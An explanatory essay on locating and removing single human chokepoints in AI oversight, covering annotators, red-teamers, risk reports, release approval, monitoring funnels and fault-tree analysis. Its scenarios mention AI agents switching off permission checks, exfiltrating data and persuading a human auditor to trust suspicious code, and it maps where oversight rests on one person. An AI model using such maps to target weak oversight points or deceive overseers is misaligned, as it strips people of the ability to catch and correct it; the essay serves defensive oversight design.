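# Single human chokepoints in AI oversight and evaluation: how to find, rank and remove them

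## Where people decide in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what an AI model has learned, what it can do and how it behaves in use, and correcting or stopping it when necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies that build the largest models leave much of this checking to software, including other AI models, but people still make decisions at many points. They rate the answers a model learns from, try to make it misbehave before its release, approve that release and read the alerts it sets off. At some of these points the outcome may rest on one person, who could make a mistake or be bribed or threatened.

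Developers mostly design their own oversight arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. The report also says that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. As a result, the people who interpret the tests have to rely more on their own judgement.

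### One model's path through the pipeline

An oversight pipeline is the series of steps a developer uses to train, test, approve and monitor a model. The example here is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to vetted customers on September 1, 2026, alongside Claude Fable 5.1, a more restricted public version of the same model. For a few steps, the best public account is about an earlier Claude model.

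Early in the process, people make decisions as annotators, contractors paid to label, rank or write examples. Anthropic reaches them through outside platforms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, describes how these workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months, and that vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. An annotator can change only their own labels, and whether that matters depends on how many others label the same kind of material.

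Training uses the labels to shape the model's behaviour. With human feedback, an annotator picks the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict such picks, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. With AI feedback, a model does the picking, guided by written principles. In this stage of training, Anthropic aims to teach Claude the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. Employees typically write such principles, or the instructions for a grading model, and a single sentence of theirs can affect every comparison the grading model makes.

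Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix or report the weakness. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had internal and external specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence work with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They rated its "uplift", the help it gave beyond what they could easily find elsewhere, from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, the score for no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. OpenAI also uses human red-teaming, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. These red-teamers supply evidence but have no vote on the release.

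Anthropic ran most of its capability tests in-house. Software does much of the scoring, but people choose the test, the scoring rule and the threshold above which a result counts. Anthropic had set that threshold at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test covers evading the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Anthropic doubts its automatic scoring, which may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would yield no working virus. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model's bearing on automated AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. External evaluations inform the launch decision, but the developer decides how much weight to give them.

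Someone then has to judge what the results mean. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months, with updates in system cards between reports. The drafting team can be small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these reports, had four authors and two internal reviewers, and METR reviewed it from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers one section of the February 2026 risk report, METR also used non-public material, including Anthropic's internal review and some of its monitoring results. An outside reviewer of this kind can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a release.

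At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers already impose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards and the company's leadership to approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of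 its approach.

Monitoring begins once people use the model, including inside the company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described how it monitored its own employees' use of Claude Code, a tool with which the model writes and runs programs. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of code edits and commands. It raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. The summaries went to "an AI control researcher", along with about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 500 flags. This researcher cannot retrain or withdraw a model, but can determine whether anybody else hears of a problem. Coverage has since grown. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the later report, lists one stream of agent traffic that Anthropic now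 monitors without sampling.

Incident response starts once somebody hears of a strange event. Staff then decide how much effort it deserves, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not tested how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. In a 2026 case, filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the human feedback platforms for eleven months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a Claude model screen every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 chosen at random. They therefore read 92 transcripts from about 133 million exchanges, and the screening model had picked most of those 92.

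It is not always clear that anyone is responsible for reviewing logs. After agents misbehaved in test environments run by outside companies, the office of US Representative Casar wrote to ask Anthropic whether network logs existed and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes asking outside testers to agree to common working rules if they handle unreleased models whose cyber safeguards Anthropic has loosened.

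### Chokepoints, false passes and false blocks

A single human chokepoint is a point in the pipeline where one person's wrong or corrupted decision determines the outcome because nothing later corrects it. For example, if a developer hires one chemist to judge whether a model helps with nerve agents, and everyone downstream accepts the chemist's score without checking it, that chemist is a chokepoint. Engineers call the smallest group of people whose joint failure produces the bad outcome a minimal cut set, and a chokepoint is a minimal cut set with one member.

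A person can decide wrongly in two ways. In a false pass, something unsafe is approved or goes unreported. For example, a researcher reads a transcript in which an agent has switched off a permission check, mistakes it for a software fault and closes the file. In a false block, something acceptable is stopped or delayed. For example, a grader misreads the scale and enters a 4 instead of a 1, and the company holds back a harmless model for a month. False blocks tend to get noticed because someone is waiting for the release and will ask about the delay, while a false pass may draw no complaints until the harm occurs.

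A person is a chokepoint only if both halves of the definition apply. The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 was not a chokepoint, because two colleagues had scored the same model much higher. Whoever set the 0.80 line was not a chokepoint for this model either. Anthropic already treated its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it had applied the matching safeguards, so a badly placed line would have changed little beyond a chart. Finding a chokepoint therefore requires identifying an important judgement, then following its effects to see whether anything would catch a mistake.

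Whether a person is a chokepoint can also depend on the type of error. If a release needs two people's approval, each is a chokepoint for false blocks, because either can block it alone. Neither is a chokepoint for false passes, because an unsafe release gets through only if both fail. If either person can approve a release alone, each is a chokepoint for false passes but not for false blocks.

### Three ways of being decisive

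Formal authority is the easiest to see because companies publish at least an outline of it. For example, a policy names the chief executive and the RSO as the people who approve a model's release.

A person can also be decisive by being the only one who looks. The researcher at the end of Anthropic's monitoring funnel has no say over deployment, but if that researcher overlooks a transcript, the people with authority have nothing to act on. It is uncertain how far this holds in practice, because "an AI control researcher" could mean the same person every week or a rota, and Anthropic also relies on employees who notice odd behaviour and on a security team with its own alarms. Those channels are better suited to conspicuous events, so a subtle one that surfaces only in a flagged transcript may well have a single reader.

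The last way a person can decide is by writing the summary or rule that everyone else relies on. Whoever writes a scoring rubric decides what counts as dangerous before grading starts, and whoever drafts a risk report decides which doubts reach the people who sign it. An approver can overrule the drafter, but knows only what the draft contains. Anthropic partly guards against this by giving the chief executive and the RSO the internal criticism along with the report, and by showing the final unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Those employees can notice a distorted conclusion, but an omission is harder to notice for anyone who did not see the underlying results.

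One person may be decisive in several of these ways. The RSO, for example, approves deployments under the policy and also decides what the policy means where its text is vague.

### What effective oversight requires

A person at a decisive point may still be unable to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of what the job takes, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It starts from the aim of reducing risk and holds that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

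Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example with a working stop button. Sterz and colleagues use the term pseudo-options for measures that give no such power, such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody acts on the overseer's objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Somebody with a conflicting interest may meet the other three conditions and still do harm.

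Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs. Their typical overseer supervises a system such as a factory robot or an admissions tool, and an annotator or a release approver fits that description slightly less well. The conditions still apply to both, because we can ask the same things of anyone whose decision ought to reduce a risk.

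In practice, the conditions interfere with one another. When a system works well nearly all the time, people stop checking it, and their knowledge and attention decay. Anthropic saw this among its own staff. Claude Code usually asks its user before running an unfamiliar command, but this review appeared weak against even simply disguised malicious commands, probably because almost nothing the users saw was malicious. Holding people accountable by making them explain their decisions may sharpen their attention, but Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, which in a safety review is a false pass. People without real power also seem to sense it. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected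 to the outcome than those who had one. This does not show that they would have decided worse.

### Why security is a separate question from accuracy

Most researchers of human oversight study how often overseers are right and how better tools, training or working conditions could help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, whose lead authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, address that problem in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They argue that adding human overseers to a system also gives attackers another target.

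The method is to treat oversight like a computer application. The first step is to draw the flow of information between the overseer and everyone the overseer deals with, including users, superiors and outside advisers. The next is to mark the boundaries between parties with different power to intervene, and look for threats wherever information crosses one. Bribery and coercion count as attacks on the four conditions. Coercion, for instance, takes away self-control because somebody else is now steering the overseer's actions.

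Accuracy is averaged over cases that nobody has chosen, so it doesn't measure how a reviewer will decide a case that an attacker has chosen. A reviewer who decides 999 files correctly and takes a bribe on the thousandth is 99.9% accurate, and would pass almost any audit based on a random sample. Honest mistakes also need different remedies from bribery and threats. More training and clearer explanations help a confused reviewer, but a reviewer under threat may already know the right decision. A second reviewer from the same team will catch many honest mistakes, but a manager who pressures one of them can pressure both.

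## Drawing the map of decisions that rest on one person

An analyst can map the chokepoints in an oversight pipeline in six steps: specify the bad outcome, list the roles, draw who directs and informs whom, mark what each person sees first-hand, look for anyone whose error alone would produce the outcome, and compare the map with what staff actually do.

Most of the techniques come from safety engineering. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used to look for harm in how the parts of a system direct and inform one another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a company that gives research work to an AI agent it does not fully trust. Mylius suggests that developers start with a single threat and one or two people, who could learn the method in a few weeks if they already worked in system safety. In a Google pilot that Mylius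 cites, two engineers working part-time on service reliability for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A map of chokepoints needs only part of that analysis and should take less time.

### Fixing the bad outcome

An STPA starts with losses, which are harms an organisation finds unacceptable, and works back to hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. In Mylius's example, the loss is stolen intellectual property and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data out of the company.

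A map of chokepoints needs an outcome definite enough that people could agree whether it happened. "The company releases a model that gives substantial help with making a nerve agent, and nobody withdraws it within a day" meets that standard, while "The company manages chemical risk badly" is too vague. The time limit determines whether someone's action after the release counts as a correction.

Such outcomes can usefully be described as a wrong document arriving at a decisive step. *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (Bishop, Conboy and colleagues, 2014) describes them this way in looking for places where a single insider could corrupt an election. One example is wrong final tallies reaching the point where officials report them to the Secretary of State. In AI oversight, the equivalent might be a risk summary that omits a dangerous result and reaches the person who approves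 the release.

The map needs to record two outcomes for every decision, one for a false pass and one for a false block. Mylius considers both for a shutdown order. The team in charge may leave the agent running while it steals data, or shut it down when it has stolen nothing. Analysts using STPA are also prompted to consider an order that comes too late or lasts too long. A late shutdown amounts to a false pass during the delay, and a shutdown that continues after the investigation ends is a false block.

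### Listing the roles

Policies usually name the approvers, system cards describe the testers, and risk reports describe monitoring. Internal logs show who actually acted. An approval log may show that one deputy signed most of last year's releases, and a list of access rights may include an engineer whom no policy mentions.

The analyst also needs a rule for whom to include. Bishop and colleagues count as a potential saboteur anyone who can change an item that goes into the final result. In an election, that includes the official or machine that records a vote, but not the voter, who only asks for it to be recorded. In AI oversight, this rule includes people with little formal standing, such as whoever maintains the spreadsheet of test scores. The rule applies regardless of intent, so the same list covers honest mistakes, deception and bribery.

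Outsiders drawing this map soon run out of documents to work from. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that a model could not secretly work against its developer. The review includes the objection that the argument relied on human oversight without defining reviewer roles, approval authority, escalation paths or how to switch a model off. An analyst working from that argument could not name the roles on the map, let alone tell which ones were held by only one person.

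Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, show how far public material can take a patient reader. They modelled a generic developer that uses an AI coding agent internally. From the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports and enacted law, they compiled one description of how such a company is supposed to run. They then applied three methods:

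- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to find what the description leaves out;
- STPA, to find orders that could be unsafe;
- the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to find harm that could build up from ordinary variation at work while every safeguard operates as designed.

Their model has fifteen controllers, meaning people, teams or systems that direct or restrain something else. Five are AI systems, four are infrastructure such as sandboxes, and six are human. The human ones are the code reviewer, the approver of unusual agent commands, a small team that audits flagged cases, the function that investigates incidents, an executive-level safety officer, and employees who report concerns.

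The public record named no one responsible for four control actions: owning the policy on what internal resources the model may reach; assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires; pausing or restricting a model the company no longer trusted; and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have owners for all four and not disclose them. Each action could therefore rest with a committee, one person or nobody.

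The record also lists no role that can narrow deployment, although it lets the safety officer widen it by allowing staff to use a model temporarily before its full audit. A table of control relationships by the same authors lists the safety officer as making decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment scope, so what is missing is mainly somebody to pull back a model already in use. That omission is serious because it leaves unclear who would correct the officer's mistake if the early deployment turned out to be unsafe. The table also lists no source of information for either of the officer's decisions.

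These findings describe published documents, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of them inside a company. They acknowledge that other analysts would draw the model differently. They used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to group them, so the list is a set of candidates. They declined to rank the hazards without operational data. Their FRAM analysis assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is a poor guide to bribery. The study's scenario is internal use of a coding agent, so annotators and pre-release graders do not appear. It lists roles but not how many people fill them, so the "small team" of auditors could be five people on a weekday and one at night.

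### Drawing who directs and informs whom

A control structure is a diagram of who can give which orders, who receives them and what information comes back. Arrows usually point down the page for orders and up for information. For each arrow, the analyst records the sender, the content and the receiver. The diagram should also include AI filters and dashboards, since a person may depend on them entirely.

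A full STPA is demanding, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends starting with a simpler technique, bow-tie analysis. The analyst writes the bad outcome in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then places the safeguards between them. In a map of chokepoints, the people on the left can prevent a false pass and the people on the right can limit the harm afterwards. If there are no people on the right, a wrong approval may go uncorrected. A bow tie treats causes as a straight chain, so the paper suggests STPA for the parts where people and systems influence one another in more complicated ways.

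An approval chart can easily omit the overseer's superior, who sends instructions, and an outside advisory board, which sends guidelines. Neither signs anything, but both can influence the person who does. Ditz and colleagues include them in their diagram.

The next task is to mark what each person sees first-hand and what they know only from a summary. A solid arrow could stand for original material and a dashed one for a summary, with a note of who wrote the summary and whether the reader can open the original. Standard STPA diagrams concentrate on orders and the feedback to them, and may miss somebody who gives no orders but supplies the facts. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for the displays in a nuclear control room, which command nothing but can mislead the operator.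 It adds a category called the unsafe information flow, in which one part of a system passes false data to another that relies on it. Someone who summarises test results for an approver can mislead the approver in the same way.

Carlucci and colleagues list a related hazard, in which a human sees critical monitoring data only after automated components have filtered it. Their remedy is to give the human access to the unfiltered source. They also describe two cases that are harder to mark on the map. In one, a code reviewer sees all of an agent's code but reads it alongside the agent's own explanation, and may confirm the explanation without judging the code independently. In the other, the monitoring system's risk score arrives after the reviewer has accepted the change. It therefore helps to write on each arrow when the information arrives.

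### Finding the people who suffice alone

Once the map is drawn, the analyst can turn it into a fault tree. The bad outcome goes at the top, with the events that could cause it below. An OR joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND joins them when all must happen. For chokepoints, each event is one person's failure, whatever its cause. The analyst can then use the tree to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of people whose joint failure produces the outcome, and *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) specifies that a minimal one contains no smaller cut set.

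Suppose five people stand between a model and its users. Grader G scores a test for a chemical danger, and red-teamer R attacks the model to look for the same danger. Both report to S, who writes a summary for the approver, A. Engineer P can change the live model without anyone else's agreement. Assume that when people do their jobs properly, G and R report any danger they find, S includes it in the summary, and A then refuses the release.

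The false pass is that users get a dangerous model. P can bring this about alone, for instance by removing a safeguard from the live version. Otherwise A has to approve the model. A may do so in spite of an accurate summary, or because S left the danger out, or because neither tester reported it. The last case requires both G and R to fail. If each letter stands for that person's failure, then:

false pass = P or A or S or (G and R)

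The minimal cut sets are {S}, {A}, {P} and {G, R}. The pair {S, G} is not minimal because S alone could cause a false pass.

Suppose that R's attacks never touch the chemical danger and only G's test covers it. R would then have nothing to report even if R worked perfectly, so G's failure alone leaves S with a clean record to summarise. {G} joins {S}, {A} and {P} as a minimal set, and {G, R} drops out because it is no longer minimal. The organisation chart doesn't show this change, because two testers still report to one summariser. An analyst therefore has to repeat the exercise for each danger and check what each test covers.

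The chokepoints are different for false blocks. Suppose the outcome is an acceptable model held back before release, and any reported danger stops the release. G or R can then cause a false block by reporting a danger that does not exist, S by writing an alarming summary, and A by refusing to sign, so each of the four is a cut set of one. Adding the second tester stopped G from being a chokepoint for false passes, but it also added another person who can stop the release by mistake. P is absent only because the outcome, as worded, does not include taking an acceptable model out of service.

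If G and R send their raw results to A as well as to S, A can see a danger that S omitted, so {S} is no longer a false-pass set. A can also see when no result supports an alarming summary, so S loses most of the power to cause a false block, though S could still delay the release if A had to wait for the summary. This works only if A reads and understands the results and S cannot edit them before they reach A. If A opens only the summary, {S} should stay on the map.

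| Arrangement | False pass, alone | False pass, only together | False block, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and R both test for the danger | S, A, P | G with R | G, R, S, A |
| Only G tests for it | G, S, A, P | none | G, R, S, A |
| Both test for it, and A also reads the raw results | A, P | G with R | G, R, A |

The pair {G, R} protects only while the two can fail separately. If they share a manager, M, who can order both to change their findings, M's failure has the same effect as theirs together, and {M} joins the list. This is a common cause, one event or pressure that corrupts several supposedly separate people at once. In nuclear engineering, *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) likewise counts a common cause as a single point of failure if it forms a cut set by itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reactor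 protection system in which one fault could disable all sixteen identical processors. With people, the analyst should look for shared employers, training and test software as well as shared managers.

An analyst who wants only the cut sets of size one can skip the algebra. For each person, the analyst supposes that this person fails while everyone else does their job, and asks whether the bad outcome still happens. Five people and two outcomes make ten questions. Finding every larger set the same way would mean checking 32 combinations for five people and 32,768 for fifteen, so big maps need software. The redundancy-guided method goes on to pairs when it finds no single points of failure. It ranks sets by size, not probability, which is reasonable for a first search but doesn't show which of several chokepoints a developer should deal with first.

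### Why fault trees suit this narrower question

Carlucci and colleagues decided against using fault trees. A fault tree traces an accident to the failure of individual parts, so it can miss harm caused by bad interactions between parts that each work as intended. It also assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Koessler and Schuett left fault trees off their list of recommended techniques for similar reasons, though they noted that the left half of a bow tie diagram is in effect a fault tree.

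The objection is a good one for the broad question of how a company might lose control of its AI systems. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that gradually grants more exceptions to its permission rules, removes alerts that rarely find anything and leaves its review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they weaken several safeguards. A tree built from individual failures has no obvious place for this gradual weakening.

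Dependence on one person is simpler. A release has a definite moment, and the analyst needs to record only that S's summary was wrong, because the approver receives the same bad summary whether S was tired, misled by a colleague, bribed or threatened. The interactions that led to S's error matter a great deal when a developer chooses a remedy, and STPA is better for finding them.

One of Mylius's scenarios shows how the two methods work together. In it, an AI agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious code is trustworthy. STPA identifies the contributing conditions: the agent has a channel for influencing the auditor, the company does not rotate its auditors, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. The missing check makes the auditor a cut set of one, whether an AI agent persuades the auditor or a person bribes them.

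Nuclear engineers have formally combined the methods in a procedure called HAZCADS. As Chen and colleagues describe it, analysts use STPA to find unsafe orders, insert these into a fault tree and solve the tree for its minimal cut sets. The redundancy-guided method extends this to systems with several layers of backup. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a reactor's displays, they assumed that wrong information would always lead the operator to a wrong decision, though they noted that real operators might do better. The example above makes the same assumption about A and S. As a result, the list will sometimes include a person who is not decisive, which seems a better mistake than leaving out someone who is.

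A fault tree requires yes-or-no answers to questions of degree. A summary can be slightly too reassuring, for example, so an analyst has to decide how reassuring it must be to count as S's failure. The analyst can count it as a failure if a competent approver who believed the summary would have approved the release.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people err at each step of a task, may also deserve a second look. Koessler and Schuett excluded it because in 2023 they saw no routine work at AI companies that could lead to catastrophe if done wrongly, but they said companies should reconsider if employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system. Staff who regularly read transcripts of flagged agent behaviour now do something close to that. The technique could help estimate how often they make honest mistakes, but not how they would act under threat.

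### Checking the map against practice

A map made only from documents shows how the work is supposed to go, which may differ from how it is done. Bishop and colleagues read training materials, but they also interviewed election officials and watched elections. They then took their first model back to the officials and revised it until it was detailed enough. The people who do the work can also help draw the map from the start. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found a full STPA too complex for a group exercise, so the researchers asked participants to concentrate on the control structure and completed the rest of the analysis later.

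The analyst should draw the map for the thinnest staffing the company allows, such as a night shift or the last week of December, as well as for a normal working day. Suppose A now receives the raw results, but S stands in for A every August while A is on holiday. For that month S both writes the summary and acts on it, so {S} is back on the list.

An override can add one chokepoint and remove another. If a chief executive, E, can overrule A's refusal, then E can cause a false pass alone. But A's mistaken refusal is no longer final, provided E hears of it and recognises the mistake. Informal overrides are harder to find. In another of Mylius's scenarios, a security team detects that an agent is stealing data but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. The team formally controls the shutdown but lacks the authority to insist on it when research leaders resist.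 One way to find such cases is to ask when somebody last refused a request and what happened next.

Somebody like P often exists because a company wants an emergency route for repairing a live model quickly. The analyst should find out who can use the route, how often they used it last year and when anyone else looked at each change. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents involving AI agents, argues that monitoring after the fact cannot prevent a consequential action, so a safeguard has to pause the action before it takes effect. If a colleague reviews P's emergency changes the next morning, P is still a chokepoint for any harm that can happen overnight.

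A second signature may also be a weaker check than it appears. The same work describes "nominal approval", in which a person routinely confirms a recommendation without examining the evidence. If approver B always signs whatever A has signed, the map should show only {A}, even if the documents name both. This applies even under a k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of n named people to agree. A developer can test for nominal approval by slipping proposals that ought to fail into the queue, then measuring how many the reviewer rejects, how long each decision takes and how heavy the workload is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds conditions to check for each reviewer: expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. A reviewer who lacks one of these may still catch an occasional error, but the analyst should not rely on them to do so.

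Incidents and near misses provide another check on the tree. If an unsafe change reached users by a route that isn't in the tree, the tree was incomplete. Analysts usually use minimal cut sets to find what could go wrong, but *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how they can also help explain why something did go wrong. A new model should also prompt a revision of the tree because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, it can behave differently overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the old one.

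The finished map needs protection because it lists the people who can each cause a false pass, and malicious actors could exploit that information. Koessler and Schuett warn of the same risk with some bow-tie diagrams. The working copy can use role codes, with the names in a separate file that few people can open. For sensitive operational data, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing aggregate or redacted figures and giving the full details to a designated auditor under confidentiality. A developer could likewise publish how many chokepoints it had found and removed, and tell only the auditor where the remaining ones were.

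## Measuring how much one annotator controls

An approver's failure either settles an outcome or doesn't, but an annotator's is harder to place on the map because a developer may employ thousands of annotators, each supplying a small part of the data. The analyst therefore needs to measure each annotator's control, which is the share of training items whose final label that annotator could decide if everyone else's labels stayed the same. A first estimate requires the number of labels per item, each annotator's share of all labels, and the rate at which annotators agree.

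### From a label to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train its reward model, which predicts annotators' choices.

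The reward model gives each answer a score, r. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a lead in score into a predicted probability that a person will prefer that answer. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and nine prefer A. The loss is lowest when A leads by log(9/1), about 2.2. If one of the nine switches sides, the best lead falls to log(8/2), about 1.4, and A still wins. If only one person compared the answers, switching that label makes training push the scores the opposite way. Labels on similar prompts may partly undo the damage, provided there are enough of them.

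Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the comparisons from each prompt, so a ranking of nine answers counts about as much as a ranking of four. To work out a worker's share, an analyst should therefore count rankings, not comparisons. Written example answers need a separate count because each has a single author, whom nobody can outvote.

Anthropic's early method gave workers more control because they chose the topic as well as the label. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote a message, chose between two answers and continued the conversation from the one they chose. In the last phase, Anthropic retrained its models roughly every week and used the new ones to produce the next answers for workers to compare, so a run of bad labels could have influenced later data within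 about a week.

### The three numbers

Most InstructGPT comparisons had a label from only one contractor, because more labels would have cost more. Some open datasets now use several annotators per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people independently judged each of 40,476 samples. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four labels per item, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

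Commercial practice may be closer to the old pattern. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to test a training method and kept one label in four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Outsiders can't easily check whether one label is still typical. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that professional workforces label the data for the most popular models, but that the companies keep the process closed.

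The next number is each worker's share of the labels. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, so each supplied 2.5% on average. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found at one stage that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 annotators, whose average share is below 0.02%. But a few workers can supply much of the data even when the workforce is large. The Next Web reported that 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, and they may have used them very unevenly. The useful figures are therefore the largest single share and the smallest number of workers who together supply half the labels.

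Another check is to compute a result in two ways: by averaging over all judgements, and by averaging each annotator's judgements first and then averaging across annotators, so that every annotator counts equally. A large gap between the two would suggest that a few prolific annotators had a disproportionate influence on the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes both averages, which differed by less than one point in every category.

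These calculations require a worker code on every label. Codes are safer than names, since leaked names would help anyone who wanted to reach the contractors. Some datasets have neither. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) had to leave out two of four public datasets because one had no items labeled by more than one person and the other included only combined scores.

The last number, agreement between annotators, is lower than many readers might expect. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If each worker independently picks the better answer with probability q, two workers agree with probability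 q² + (1−q)². On this simple model, 72.6% agreement means each worker is right about 84% of the time, and 63% means about 76%.

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators changing their own minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a changed label is weak evidence of dishonesty.

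Published agreement figures are also hard to compare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.89, but it used a version that penalizes small differences only lightly, and calculated it after discarding outlying labels and the most disputed samples. To estimate how much one annotator controls, an analyst needs agreement measured before the data is cleaned.

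### Working out one worker's control

A worker who supplies the only label on 5% of items controls 5% of the data. If two other people also label each of those items and the majority decides, the worker's vote matters only where the other two disagree. If pairs of workers disagree 25% of the time, the worker decides 25% of that 5%, or 1.25% of the data. On the rest, the other two can outvote the worker, and a worker who kept choosing the worse answer would leave a record of many lone dissents.

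The result depends on the disagreement rate. Anthropic's early figure implies a rate of 37%, which raises control to 1.85%. Jha found that the two experts on an item in MultiPref gave different labels 50.1% of the time, which would raise control to 2.5%.

Five labels per item reduce control further, because a worker then decides the label only when the other four split evenly. If errors are independent, a 25% disagreement rate produces an even split on 9.4% of items, and control falls to about 0.5%. In practice, disagreement tends to be concentrated on difficult items. In an extreme case, everybody agrees on half the items and guesses on the other half. Any two workers still disagree 25% of the time, but four workers now split evenly on 18.75% of items, so the worker's control is about 0.9%.

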